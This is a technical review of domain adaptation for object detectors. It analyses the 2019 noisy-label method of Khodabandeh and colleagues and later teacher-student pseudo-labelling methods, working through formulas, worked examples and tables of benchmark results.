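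*Trust Functions* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the arrangement of the data allows them to be corrected. It adds that confident wrong labels can destabilise a student under domain shift. The newer proofs of correction cover a wider range of students and teachers, but they still require a favourable arrangement of the data, which a user without target labels can seldom verify.

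### From single labels to boxes

All of these theorems concern classification, and detection labels can have kinds of errors that classification labels cannot. One could try to apply the theorems to detection by treating each candidate region of an image as an example, with "background" as an extra class. A missed pedestrian is then a pedestrian region mislabeled as background, and the expansion theorem seems to apply.

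Its conditions are hard to meet, though. In the fog test with RF-DETR, the detector missed 28.6% of objects. Even if every class had that error rate, c could be at most 3.5, and the guarantee would leave at least 80% of the errors in place. A class with a miss rate above one third, as motorcycles may have had, would remove the guarantee altogether. The British hedgehog model exceeded that limit, missing more than half of the hedgehogs even before any threshold was applied.

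Separation is also a problem, because many regions have close neighbours of a different true class. Under the usual threshold, a region that overlaps a pedestrian's box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as a pedestrian, while one a few pixels to the side, at 0.49, counts as background. If μ rises from 0.5% to 5% in the earlier example with c = 6, the upper bound on the student's error rises from 6.0% to 16.8%, which is above the teacher's error of 12%.

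The framework does not apply to badly placed boxes, because it uses the labels of neighbouring examples to correct a class, and a box's position is a set of numbers. Consistency also cannot correct a bias that all the neighbours share, because a student could reproduce the bias and still be perfectly consistent. Examples of such bias are the distance errors from the raised camera in CARLA and the source domain's rule for how much of a pedestrian to box.

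## The 2019 experiment that treated detections as noisy labels

Khodabandeh and colleagues published their method in 2019, a year before the expansion theorem. They took its mathematics from work on noisy image labels. As far as they knew, they were the first to treat detector adaptation as a noisy-label problem.

The method has three phases:

1. Train Faster R-CNN on the labelled source images and run it on the target images. Each detection supplies a box and a class, and either may be wrong.
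2. Train a separate image classifier and use it to score the contents of every box from phase one.
3. Retrain Faster R-CNN on both domains. Source images keep their human labels, while the labels on target boxes change as training goes on.

In phase two, the classifier learned from source crops with correct labels and target crops with the detector's labels. The researchers added crops from parts of the images without boxes so that the classifier could also recognise background. For target crops, they blended the detector's label with the classifier's current prediction, which let the classifier depart from a label that fit badly with the rest of what it had learned.

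Khodabandeh and colleagues give two main reasons for using a separate classifier. It can have a more powerful design than the detector, and it can use evidence that the detector ignores, such as motion. In their experiments the classifier used only still crops, so the advantage had to come from its design. They chose Inception V4, a larger network than the Inception V2 inside the detector. Only retraining requires the classifier, so the final detector runs as fast as the original.

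A classifier given only a crop might also depend less on the background, which would help where a detector has learned to associate boats with water. The paper does not test this. The classifier is also not independent of the detector. If the detector labels most foggy trams as buses, the classifier's target crops contain the same mistake, and only the source crops counteract it.

### Correcting the class

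For each target box there are two sets of class probabilities, with background counted as a class. The detector in its current state of training gives p_det, and the classifier gives p_img. Phase three trains the detector towards a compromise q that minimises

KL(q, p_det) + α KL(q, p_img).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q, p) = Σ q(c) log(q(c)/p(c)), measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are identical. The number α sets how much the classifier counts. Collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

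(1 + α) Σ q(c) log( q(c) / [p_det(c) · p_img(c)^α]^(1/(1+α)) ).

Apart from a constant, this is 1 + α times the divergence between q and the expression in the denominator, once that expression is scaled to sum to 1. The minimum is therefore where the two are equal:

q(c) ∝ [p_det(c) · p_img(c)^α]^(1/(1+α)).

This is a weighted geometric mean. A network produces its probabilities by exponentiating raw scores, called logits, and scaling the results to sum to 1. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities is therefore the same as taking an ordinary weighted average of the logits:

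logit_q = (logit_det + α · logit_img) / (1 + α).

Suppose a box can contain only a person or background. The detector gives "person" a probability of 20%, and the classifier gives it 90%. The log odds are log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With α = 100, the weighted average of the two is 2.16, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. With α = 0.5, it is −0.19, or 45%.

In the experiments, α fell in a straight line from 100 to 0.5 over the first 50,000 training steps and stayed at 0.5 for the last 20,000. The reasoning is that the detector's predictions on target images are poor at first and deserve more weight as they improve. For the example box, if neither model changed its prediction, the label would change as follows:

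| α | Training step | Classifier's weight | Probability of "person" in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | about 45,200 | 91% | 87% |
| 1 | about 49,750 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50,000 to 70,000 | 33% | 45% |

The classifier's weight is α/(1 + α), so it drops abruptly even though α falls steadily. The weight stays above 90% for about 45,700 steps, then drops to a third within the next 4,300. The learning rate also falls to a tenth at step 50,000, so the detector does most of its learning while the classifier almost entirely determines the class labels.

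Even at α = 0.5, the label pulls the detector towards the classifier. The detector in the example gives "person" 20% and trains towards 45%. If it reaches 45%, the formula produces a new label of 65%, and the label stops moving only when the detector also gives 90%. This assumes that each update treats the label as fixed, which is standard in methods of this kind. Lowering α weakens the pull but never reverses it. The detector can end up disagreeing with the classifier only if other training examples, such as correctly labelled source images, pull it harder in the opposite direction.

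### Box positions and missed objects

The method corrects a box's position with the same α. If the phase-one box has coordinates b₀ and the detector currently predicts b, the training target is

(b + α · b₀) / (1 + α).

If the left edge of the phase-one box is at pixel 100 and the detector now puts it at pixel 112, the target is about 100.1 when α is 100 and 108 when α is 0.5. The formula comes from the same sum of two divergences, with the two boxes treated as the centres of equally wide bell curves.

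Here too, the correction changes only how strongly the box influences training. At α = 0.5, the detector's prediction is 4 pixels from its target instead of 12, so the influence is weaker, but a detector trained on this box alone would still drift back to pixel 100. Better-placed boxes on similar cars can outweigh one bad box, but not an error that all the boxes share.

Objects that the detector missed in phase one have no box, so some of the "hard negatives" that Faster R-CNN trains on as background in target images are really objects. Khodabandeh and colleagues therefore soften the label for hard negatives, giving background a probability of 1 − ε and dividing the remaining ε equally among the C object classes. With eight classes and an ε of 0.1, for instance, the label is 90% background and 1.25% for each class.

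This limits the damage from a missed pedestrian, but it doesn't turn the region into a pedestrian example. If the detector gives the region a 40% probability of being a person, training on a label of 1.25% still pushes that probability down sharply. Every background region gets the same label, whether it contains a missed person or bare asphalt, so the label doesn't indicate where the missed objects are.

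The corrections also apply only to the detector's last stage. The component that proposes candidate boxes trains on the phase-one boxes unchanged. Khodabandeh and colleagues justify this by noting that the component ignores class, but it does depend on where the boxes are, and a missing box trains it to treat an object as background. In the *ContextShift* experiments, unfamiliar backgrounds caused misses mainly by preventing usable candidates from forming, and softening labels in the last stage does not fix that.

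### The 2018 methods used for comparison

The leading method at the time was feature alignment, in the form introduced in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). It adds to Faster R-CNN small domain classifiers that learn to tell whether features come from a source or a target image. The detector continues to learn from the labelled source boxes, but it also adjusts its features to make the domains harder to tell apart. Researchers call this training adversarial because the classifiers and the detector have opposing objectives. The aim is to reduce the distance between domains that appears in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

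One domain classifier works on each image patch to handle differences in lighting and style. Another works on the features of each candidate box to handle differences in the objects' size and appearance. A third term in the loss penalises disagreement between the two. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Cityscapes as the source and Foggy Cityscapes as the target, AP50 rose from 18.8 to 25.7 with the patch classifier alone, to 26.6 with both classifiers, and to 27.6 when the third term was added.

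Alignment also improved the detector's candidate boxes. In the transfer from KITTI to Cityscapes, the researchers measured how well the best of the top 300 candidates overlapped each true object, and the average overlap rose from 18.8% to 30.3% with alignment. This is an advantage over training on the detector's own boxes, because alignment can improve the proposal stage without first finding the objects that the detector misses.

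The other comparison was with plain pseudo-labelling, for which Khodabandeh and colleagues cite *Cross-Domain Weakly-Supervised Object Detection through Progressive Domain Adaptation* (Inoue, Furuta and colleagues, 2018). The original method had more information, because it was given a list of the classes present in each target training image. It adapted a detector from photographs to clip art, watercolours and comics. It first trained the detector on labelled photographs that an image translator had repainted in the target style. It then labelled each real target image by taking the highest-scoring box for every class on the list.

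On clip art, the two steps together raised AP50 from 26.8 to 46.0, compared with 55.4 for an oracle. Without the class lists, Inoue and colleagues could label only the single most confident box in each image. Pseudo-labelling then lowered AP50 from 26.8 to 25.3 when used alone, and from 38.0 to 32.7 when used after training on the repainted photographs. The images contain about three objects each, so labelling one box means that training treats most of the objects as background.

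Khodabandeh and colleagues used a simplified version of Inoue and colleagues' method, without class lists or repainted images. It keeps every detection above a fixed threshold and retrains once. Its scores therefore measure basic self-training and provide little evidence about the full method.

### Results on four transfers

The researchers tested transfers among four driving datasets. The fog test uses the densest of three fog levels and covers eight classes, while the other tests cover only cars. The table gives AP50, with each correction added to those above it.

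| Training | SIM10K → Cityscapes | Cityscapes → Foggy | KITTI → Cityscapes | Cityscapes → KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 31.08 | 31.92 | 31.10 | 56.21 |
| Plain pseudo-labels | 39.05 | 33.90 | 40.23 | 73.84 |
| Feature alignment | 40.10 | 34.70 | 40.57 | 73.76 |
| Class correction | 41.28 | 35.62 | 42.03 | 76.36 |
| + box correction | 41.83 | 36.06 | 42.39 | 76.93 |
| + softened background | 42.56 | 36.45 | 42.98 | 77.61 |
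| Oracle | 68.10 | 43.52 | 68.10 | 90.13 |
| Share of gap recovered by full method | 31% | 39% | 32% | 63% |

The full method scored highest on all four transfers, but retraining on confident detections as plain pseudo-labels achieved most of its gain on three of them: 69% from SIM10K, 77% from KITTI to Cityscapes, and 82% from Cityscapes to KITTI. Plain pseudo-labels also scored within about a point of feature alignment on all four transfers.

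Fog is the exception. Plain pseudo-labels gained only 2.0 points there, compared with 4.5 for the full method. That fits the evidence that fog mainly causes missed objects, since a detector can't label objects it doesn't find.

The size of the method's advantage over feature alignment depends on the baseline. On SIM10K, the paper describes its improvement as more than triple that of feature alignment because it measures both from the pseudo-label score, which gives gains of 3.5 and 1.05 points. Measured from the source-only detector, the gains are 11.5 and 9.0 points, so the method's gain is about a quarter larger.

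The fog scores also show how much a baseline can vary between papers. The source-only detector scored 31.92 here, higher than Chen and colleagues' detector scored after alignment (27.6). Alignment gained 8.8 points in their paper and 2.8 here. On the other three transfers, alignment gained at least as much as in the original paper, so a stronger starting point does not always reduce the gain. The comparison would still be hard to interpret without a source-only model trained in the same way as the adapted ones.

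Khodabandeh and colleagues used all of KITTI for both adaptation and testing, as Chen and colleagues had done, so the detector was tested on images it had already retrained on, using its own labels. Its score of 77.61 may therefore not carry over to new images from the same streets. If the oracle also trained on all of those images, as the description suggests, its 90.13 is too high as well, and the 63% could be wrong in either direction.

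Class correction raised the scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over plain pseudo-labels, which was about two thirds of the full method's gain over them in every transfer. Box correction added 0.4 to 0.6 points, and the softened background added 0.4 to 0.7.

The paper reports one score per setting and no measure of random variation between training runs, which matters because these last gains are small. *Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training* (RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.6 points over five runs for the scores of adapted detectors. All eight small changes in the table are improvements, so it is unlikely that both corrections are useless, but the exact sizes of the gains are unreliable.

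The class scores in fog cast some doubt on how the softened background helps. Cityscapes contains far more people and cars than trains or motorcycles, so a correction for missed objects should help the common classes. But adding it lowered the scores for people (35.3 to 35.1), riders (42.9 to 42.2) and cars (50.3 to 49.2). The average rose because trucks, buses, trains and motorcycles each gained between 1.5 and 2.3 points. Scores for rare classes fluctuate more because they are computed from fewer objects. The correction may also have made the detector more likely to predict rare classes, because the softened label gives a train the same small probability as a person.

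### How much the second classifier contributed

Khodabandeh and colleagues attribute their results to robust training, but class correction uses a larger network, replaces all-or-nothing labels with probabilities, and averages the classifier's prediction with the detector's. According to a footnote, switching class correction off gives results similar to plain pseudo-labelling. This confirms that the combination matters, but the experiments never test the changes separately, so they don't show which ones are responsible.

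Two additional experiments would have helped show whether the method needed both the averaging and the separate classifier. One would train the detector on the classifier's probabilities with α kept very high, so that the detector's own predictions never counted. If the score stayed the same, the averaging would be unnecessary. The other would keep the formula but replace the classifier's probabilities with the detector's own from phase one. If the gain remained, the classifier would be unnecessary.

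RoyChowdhury and colleagues come fairly close to the second experiment. They adapted Faster R-CNN to faces in surveillance video and to pedestrians in bad weather or poor light, without a second classifier. Their pseudo-labels came from confident detections and from a tracker, a program that follows an object from frame to frame and can supply a box where the detector has missed it. They compared a label of 1 for every box with the softer label

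λs + (1 − λ),

where s is the detector's score for the box and λ is between 0 and 1. A detection that scores 0.83 gets a label of 0.88 when λ is 0.7. Boxes found only by the tracker use the detection threshold in place of s.

| | Faces, AP50 | Pedestrians, AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Confident detections, labels of 1 | 17.3 | 26.2 |
| Detections and tracker boxes, labels of 1 | 17.3 | 27.1 |
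| Detections and tracker boxes, best soft labels | 20.8 | 28.6 |

Soft labels added up to 3.5 points for faces and 1.5 for pedestrians, about as much as class correction added in the driving tests. The worst of the five ways of softening the labels still added 1.8 and 0.9 points. So part of Khodabandeh and colleagues' gain may have come from using probabilities as labels, whichever network produced them. The comparison is indirect because the tasks and the detectors' underlying networks differ.

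RoyChowdhury and colleagues also varied the detection threshold when training on both detections and tracker boxes, all with labels of 1. For faces, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the retrained detector's score from 17.3 to 11.7, well below the score of the detector that had not been adapted. For pedestrians, the same change lowered the score by only 1.4 points. If plain pseudo-labelling is as sensitive to the threshold, choosing a poor threshold for it would make any more elaborate method look better.

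The best evidence for the averaging comes from the work that inspired it. *Toward Robustness against Label Noise in Training Deep Discriminative Neural Networks* (Vahdat, 2017) trained networks to list the objects in photographs, using caption words as noisy labels. A fifth of the training images also had correct labels. The method used the same weighted sum of two divergences to combine the network's predictions with an auxiliary model of how caption words relate to true labels.

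In a second experiment, Vahdat replaced the caption words with noisier labels, the Flickr tags on the same photographs, and compared the corrected labels with the true ones. The corrected labels had an average precision of 49.4% at the start of training, when the auxiliary model had nearly all the weight. By the end, the network's contribution had raised this to 69.4%, so in this setting averaging produced better labels than the auxiliary model could alone.

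But Vahdat's auxiliary model did not take the images as input. It used only relationships such as the tag "puppy" probably meaning there is a dog, so a network that processed the image could add a great deal. In the detector experiment, the second classifier processes the same object as the detector and is the larger network, so the detector has less to contribute. Vahdat's images also involved no domain shift, and the correct labels helped keep the corrections accurate. When a source model is wrong about nearly every image of a certain kind (unbounded noise), the detector and a classifier trained partly on its labels may well give the same wrong answer.

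The second classifier and the soft labels probably account for most of the gain from class correction, because the schedule relies mainly on that classifier for so long. The published numbers don't rule out a larger role for the averaging. Either way, class correction added roughly two points, less than plain pseudo-labels had already gained in three of the four transfers.

### What α = 0 means

The paper describes plain pseudo-labelling as the special case in which α is 0 throughout training, but this conflicts with its own formula. When α = 0, the class label q and the target position are both the detector's current predictions, so the last stage has nothing to learn from the target boxes. Plain pseudo-labelling instead trains at full strength on fixed labels from phase one.

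For box positions, the formula matches plain pseudo-labelling when α is infinitely large, because the target is then the phase-one box. For classes, no value of α makes the two match. A very large α gives the classifier's prediction, not the class the detector assigned in phase one.

Khodabandeh and colleagues most likely trained their baseline in the ordinary way, as their description in words implies, and mentioned α = 0 by mistake. Training on plain pseudo-labels raised the KITTI score by 17.6 points, which supports this reading but doesn't prove it. If α had been 0, only the proposal stage could have learned from the target boxes.

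Vahdat's paper treats training directly on the noisy caption words and setting α to 0 as separate baselines. With the smaller images and one of the two networks tested, the first scored 56.9, the second 48.5, and the full method 66.6. Vahdat's model has extra parts that still learn from the noisy labels when α is 0, so its 48.5 does not predict a detector's score. Vahdat also found it better to stop lowering α before it reached zero, which may be why the detector schedule ends at 0.5.

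### Later scores

By December 2020, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) had slightly surpassed these scores in *A Free Lunch for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection without Source Data*, without using the source images during adaptation. They scored 44.6 from KITTI to Cityscapes, compared with 43.0 for the 2019 method, and 42.9 on SIM10K, compared with 42.56. Their paper lists the 2019 SIM10K result as 43.0, but 42.56 is the published figure.

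This small lead is weak evidence about which procedure adapts better, because the detectors performed differently before adaptation. From KITTI to Cityscapes, Li and colleagues reported a source-only score of 36.4 and an oracle score of 58.5, compared with 31.1 and 68.1 in the 2019 experiments. The newer method gained fewer points (8.2 against 11.9) but closed a slightly larger share of the gap between its source-only and oracle scores (37% against 32%).

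Li and colleagues also identify a weakness that no adjustment of α would fix. They counted the true objects that a source-trained Faster R-CNN had boxed in two transfers that Khodabandeh and colleagues had used, KITTI to Cityscapes and Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes. Even with the confidence threshold close to zero, more than half of the objects had no matching box, and most of these were small or partly hidden. False boxes were a much smaller problem. A second classifier can relabel the boxes that the detector has drawn, but most of the errors in these labels were objects it had missed.

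## How later training methods limit the damage from wrong labels

Khodabandeh and colleagues ran their detector over the target images only once, so any object it missed never got a box. Most later methods relabel the images throughout training, so the detector can pick up objects it missed at the start as it improves. But a mistake can also reappear in the next round of labels with a higher score.

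### The teacher-student loop

The standard design, Mean Teacher, keeps two copies of one detector. As *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) describes it, each training step on target images has three parts:

1. The teacher receives a lightly altered image, for example cropped or flipped. Its detections above a confidence threshold become the labels.
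2. The student receives a heavily altered copy of the same image, with blur, changed colours or blanked-out patches, and trains to reproduce those labels.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The third part follows the formula

θ_T ← α θ_T + (1 − α) θ_S,

where θ_T and θ_S are the weights of the teacher and the student, and α is a number just below 1. Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the teacher and 3.0 in the student, and α is 0.999. After one step the teacher's weight is 2.001. If the student's weight stayed at 3.0, the teacher's would reach 2.5 after about 690 steps and 2.9 after about 2,300. The teacher is therefore a running average of recent students.

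Averaging reduces random fluctuations. If a student weight varied independently at every step, the teacher's version would fluctuate only about 2% as much. Successive students are nearly the same model, so the real reduction is smaller. Averaging does not remove an error that all the recent students share.

The heavy alterations stop the student from copying its teacher. Suppose the teacher recognises a pedestrian mainly by her legs. If a grey patch hides the legs in the student's copy of the image, the student has to find her by her head and shoulders, so it may later find someone whose legs are behind a parked car. This is a practical version of the consistency term in the expansion theorem.

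He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher for Source-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, measured the effect of hiding parts of the student's training images. They adapted a detector from Cityscapes to the densest level of Foggy Cityscapes without using the source images. AP50 was 29.5 for the source-only detector, 37.4 after the plain teacher-student loop, and 39.8 when the student also trained on extra copies with half of each image hidden in 64-pixel squares.

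### How an error grows until training collapses

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the teacher gives a hedge a score of 0.55 for "car".

1. The score passes the threshold, so the hedge gets the label "car", exactly like a real car.
2. The student trains towards a score of 1 for the hedge and reaches, say, 0.8.
3. The teacher's weights follow the student's, and its own score for the hedge rises.
4. Other hedges that used to score 0.45 now pass the threshold and become labels too.

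The opposite happens to a pedestrian in the shade who scores 0.45. She gets no label, so training treats her as background. Her score falls in the student and then in the teacher. The threshold pushes borderline scores towards 1 or 0, whether or not that is correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias, and if enough labels are wrong, accuracy can collapse.

*MC-PanDA++* (Martinović, Šarić and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse in panoptic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class and separates individual objects. The source dataset was Cityscapes and the target was ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The paper scores models by panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many segments a model finds with how well their outlines fit. The source-only model scored 48.7. The plain loop lowered this to 43.3, and the number of false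 objects rose sharply during training.

**Training without source images.** Labelled source images give the student some correct labels at every training step. If the student starts calling hedges cars, training on source images that contain hedges lowers the car score it gives them. In *TITAN*, Ashraf and Bashir (2025) describe these images as an anchor that normally keeps errors from building up in the student and passing into the teacher.

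Without labelled source images in the batch, the student can satisfy its training objective by reproducing a bad teacher's labels. In the extreme case, none of the teacher's detections pass the threshold, so every region is labelled background and a student that detects nothing matches the labels perfectly. If the batch also included source images, that student would have a large error on every labelled car.

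The gains in fog show that source-free training doesn't always collapse, but it seems more fragile on some other kinds of images. *VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer* (2025) reports that noisy labels frequently cause collapse in remote sensing.

Training on labelled source images as well may not prevent damage from wrong labels either. Half of every batch in the ACDC experiment came from labelled Cityscapes images, and the model still got worse. Those images show clear daytime streets, so they do little to correct errors that appear only in snow or at night.

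### Thresholds and the balance between false and missed objects

Raising the confidence threshold removes false labels but leaves more real objects unlabelled. VCR, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection*, provide figures for a similar trade-off in fog. Their detector, YOLOv10, has two output branches. One gives a single box per object, and the other gives several, from which a later step removes duplicates. The first produced labels with a precision of 0.923 and a recall of 0.446. The second had a precision of 0.847 and a recall of 0.469. For every 1,000 true objects, that works out as follows:

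| Source of labels | Correct boxes | False boxes | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box per object | 446 | 37 | 554 |
| Several boxes per object | 469 | 85 | 531 |

Switching to the second branch finds 23 more objects and adds 48 false boxes. In Ryoo and colleagues' tests, missed objects did about 1.4 times as much damage as false boxes. At that rate the switch would do more harm than good, although the rate may not hold for self-training, where errors are not random. With either branch, missed objects far outnumber false boxes.

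VCR did better by combining the two branches. It kept the confident boxes from the first branch and added high-scoring boxes from the second only if they had little or no overlap with those already kept. This raised the labels' F1 score by 10.7%.

The best threshold varies between methods. In the fog experiment by He et al., the labels came from both the teacher and the student. With the student's threshold at 0.5, raising the teacher's from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the final AP50 from 45.5 to 42.9. This 2.6-point loss exceeds the method's 1.9-point lead over the best earlier source-free method with the same type of detector.

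Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, found that a much lower threshold worked best when adapting a detector from photographs to comics. The detector scored 47.8 with a threshold of 0.05 and 47.3 with either 0.1 or 0.3, but only 40.2 with 0.01. Their method merges new detections with older labels, which may make it more tolerant of weak detections. Both studies used labelled target images to compare thresholds, so a user without such labels could not tell whether 0.4 or 0.05 was the better choice.

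### Soft targets and low-confidence detections

A threshold turns a score of 0.55 into full certainty. Soft targets avoid this by giving the student the teacher's probability as the label. In *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the loss

L = −|t − p|^β [ t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p) ],

where t is the teacher's probability, p is the student's, and β is a positive constant. The part in square brackets is ordinary cross-entropy with t as the label. The factor in front shrinks the loss as the two probabilities approach each other, so training concentrates on disagreements.

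With soft targets, if the teacher gives the hedge a 0.6 probability of being a car, the loss is zero when the student also gives 0.6. A hard label would keep pushing the student towards 1. Soft targets therefore weaken the second step of the collapse, where the student becomes more certain than its teacher. They do not correct the error, because the student still learns that the hedge is probably a car.

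The same method also guards against badly placed boxes. Its detector, FCOS, makes a prediction at every position on a grid and estimates how central that position is within the object, which serves as a measure of box quality. The student learns from a position only if both the class probability and this estimate pass their thresholds. The loss leaves out all other positions, so a doubtful region is not automatically treated as background.

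In fog, repeated retraining on thresholded labels gave an AP50 of 41.2. Adding the new loss within a teacher-student loop raised it to 48.3. This change introduced an averaged teacher and heavy alterations along with the soft targets, so the 7.1-point gain does not measure the effect of soft targets alone. RoyChowdhury and colleagues isolated that effect better in a 2019 experiment and found gains of up to 3.5 points.

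Soft targets also make it safer to use detections that a threshold would discard. High thresholds mostly select objects that the detector already detects easily, according to *Enhancing Source-Free Domain Adaptive Object Detection with Low-confidence Pseudo Label Distillation* (2024). Its method keeps the confident labels, then examines candidate boxes that do not overlap them heavily. It discards each box's background score and strengthens its object-class scores.

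Suppose a candidate scores 70% background, 24% pedestrian and 6% rider. Dropping the background and rescaling the rest gives 80% pedestrian and 20% rider. The student learns from these softer labels if the object score is high enough, with more weight on candidates that look more like objects. This can recover the pedestrian in the shade if the detector proposed a box for her. A patch of wall with the same class scores would get the same label, so the method relies on its filter and weights to separate the two.

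### The bias towards easy objects

More accurate labels do not necessarily produce a better detector. Fu and colleagues started from SimROD, a method in which a large detector adapts to the target domain and then labels images for a small one. SimROD refreshes the large detector's labels once, halfway through its training. When the researchers refreshed them more often, the labels became more accurate, but the detector's AP50 on comics fell from 46.5 to 46.1.

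Their explanation is that the additional correct labels were mostly for objects the detector already handled well. They call an example simple if its loss is 0.3 or less. When the loss covers only the class label, this means the detector gives the labelled class a probability of at least 74%. Training on such an example barely changes the weights, and simple examples remained a large share of the correct labels throughout training.

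Their remedy, DeSimPL, makes three changes:

- **Merged labels.** Training starts with boxes that score above 0.6. At each refresh, the method averages matching old and new boxes, weighted by confidence, and admits new detections with scores as low as 0.05. If the old box has its left edge at pixel 100 and a score of 0.9, and the new one has 110 and 0.6, the merged edge is at 104.
- **Weighted box positions.** A label with a confidence of 0.3 or less counts less when the detector learns where to put its boxes. A score of 0.2, for instance, gives it a weight of 0.2.
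- **Adversarial images.** The method changes every pixel very slightly in the direction that most increases the detector's loss, which makes easy objects harder.

The table shows the large detector's AP50 as Fu and colleagues added these changes. VOC is a collection of everyday photographs, while Clipart and Comic contain drawings.

| Training | KITTI → Cityscapes | SIM10K → Cityscapes | VOC → Clipart | VOC → Comic |
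|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 51.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| SimROD | 53.2 | 56.8 | 58.9 | 46.5 |
| SimROD, frequent refreshes | 53.3 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 46.1 |
| SimROD, merged labels | 53.8 | 58.0 | 60.9 | 48.6 |
| + weighted box positions | 54.1 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 49.0 |
| + adversarial images | 54.4 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 51.1 |

DeSimPL added about 5 points on drawings but only 1 to 2 on streets. These results are stronger evidence that the method works than that a large share of simple examples slows learning. The adversarial images contributed about half of the gain on drawings, and they may help for reasons unrelated to simple examples, as many kinds of image alteration do. Any detector that has learned its labels will have a low loss on them, so a large share of simple examples could be a sign that learning has slowed rather than the cause.

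A large teacher can distort the usual measure, which is the share of the gap to the oracle that a detector recovers. On comics, the small detector rose from 18.2 to 39.5, almost equal to its oracle's 39.8, which would mean it recovered 99% of the gap. But the oracle learned from only 1,000 labelled comics, while the small detector also had labelled photographs and a much larger detector to learn from. SimROD without DeSimPL already reached 37.6.

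Another way to counter the bias is to give difficult objects more weight. In *Source-Free Object Detection with Detection Transformer*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply the classification loss for each prediction by

w = (1 − s)^0.2,

where s is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the teacher's features respond to that part of the image. A prominent car with s = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.63, and a faint one with s = 0.1 gets 0.98.

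The complete method raised AP50 in fog to 44.9, compared with 37.8 for the plain loop, 29.6 for the source-only model and 48.7 for an oracle. It closed 80% of the gap between the source-only model and the oracle, while the plain loop closed 43%. Compared with the plain loop, AP50 rose from 23.5 to 33.9 for trucks and from 23.9 to 36.9 for trains, but fell from 61.5 to 60.6 for cars. The extra weight on difficult objects is only one possible cause of these changes, because the method has several other parts, including one that separates the classes more clearly.

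### Weighting labels by their estimated quality

Difficult objects are also the ones that a teacher most often gets wrong, so giving them more weight can strengthen bad labels. Martinović and colleagues weight the labels in the opposite direction, by how reliable they seem. For each object outline that the teacher draws, they compute

λ = (pixels in the outline with confidence above τ) / (all pixels in the outline).

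They multiply the loss for the outline by λ. If 900 of the 1,000 pixels in a car's outline pass the threshold τ, the label keeps 90% of its influence on where the student draws that outline. A false car with only 100 confident pixels keeps 10%. The researchers compared λ with the true quality of the outlines on ACDC and found an average rank correlation of 0.61 over 19 classes. (A value of 1 would mean that λ always put the outlines in the right order.)

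They also select which pixels to train the student on. They exclude pixels where the teacher's confidence is low and, among the rest, concentrate on those where the student is uncertain. This focuses training on harder pixels without using the teacher's low-confidence labels. It also helps with some missed objects, because pixels that belong to no outline have the lowest confidence, so the outline loss excludes them instead of treating them as correct background.

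The table gives panoptic quality, averaged over three runs for the adapted models. MUSES contains real driving images taken in bad conditions, Synthia contains computer-generated images of streets, and Vistas contains street photographs from around the world.

| Training | Cityscapes → ACDC | Cityscapes → MUSES | Synthia → Cityscapes | Synthia → Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 48.7 | 42.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
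| Plain loop | 43.3 | 49.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 |
| + outline weights | 53.5 | 50.6 | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| + pixel selection | 55.5 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 44.2 |

The plain loop lowered the score by more than 5 points on ACDC and raised it by more than 7 on MUSES. Both targets contain fog, rain, snow and darkness, so a user could hardly have predicted this difference. The weights helped most on ACDC and Vistas, where the plain loop had not improved the model. This fits the idea that the weights prevent errors from reinforcing themselves.

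The weights introduced another threshold to choose. With fixed values of τ between 0.5 and 0.99, the score from Synthia to Vistas varied between 37.2 and 44.4, and the lowest came from a middling value, 0.8. The researchers therefore gave each class k its own threshold and let it adjust during training:

τ_k ← α τ_k + (1 − α) δ_k,

where δ_k is the confidence of the teacher's most confident outline of that class in the current batch. Scores then stayed between 43.6 and 44.8 whatever the starting value. For someone without target labels, this stability may matter more than the extra accuracy, since it removes a setting that they have no means of tuning.

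Using the teacher's confidence to limit the damage from wrong labels does not protect against errors that the teacher makes confidently. When the source contained only streets, the adapted model labelled sea as road and boats as cars. It also sometimes marked people on billboards as real people. Synthia does not label road markings as road, and the adapted model kept this convention on real streets.

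### How fast the teacher should change

A teacher that follows the student quickly can label newly learned objects sooner, but it also absorbs the student's mistakes sooner. On foggy images, He and colleagues compared values of α. Accuracy rose quickly and later fell with α = 0.998, while with 0.9996 it was steadier but improved more slowly.

A small change in α greatly changes how quickly the teacher follows the student. With α = 0.998, the teacher covers half the distance to a fixed student in about 350 steps, and with 0.9996 it takes about 1,730. Each training step used eight images, so one pass through the 2,975 foggy images takes about 370 steps. The faster teacher therefore needs roughly one pass to get halfway, and the slower one needs nearly five.

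Dual-Rate Dynamic Teacher updates the teacher's weights at two speeds. At each update, it measures how strongly each weight affects the disagreement between the teacher's predictions and the current labels. The 10% of weights with the strongest effect use α = 0.997, and the rest use 0.9996. The labels combine the teacher's and student's detections, with duplicates removed.

| Training in fog | AP50 |
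|---|---|
| Teacher-student loop with hidden patches | 39.8 |
| + combined labels | 41.3 |
| + two update speeds | 44.6 |
| + both | 45.5 |

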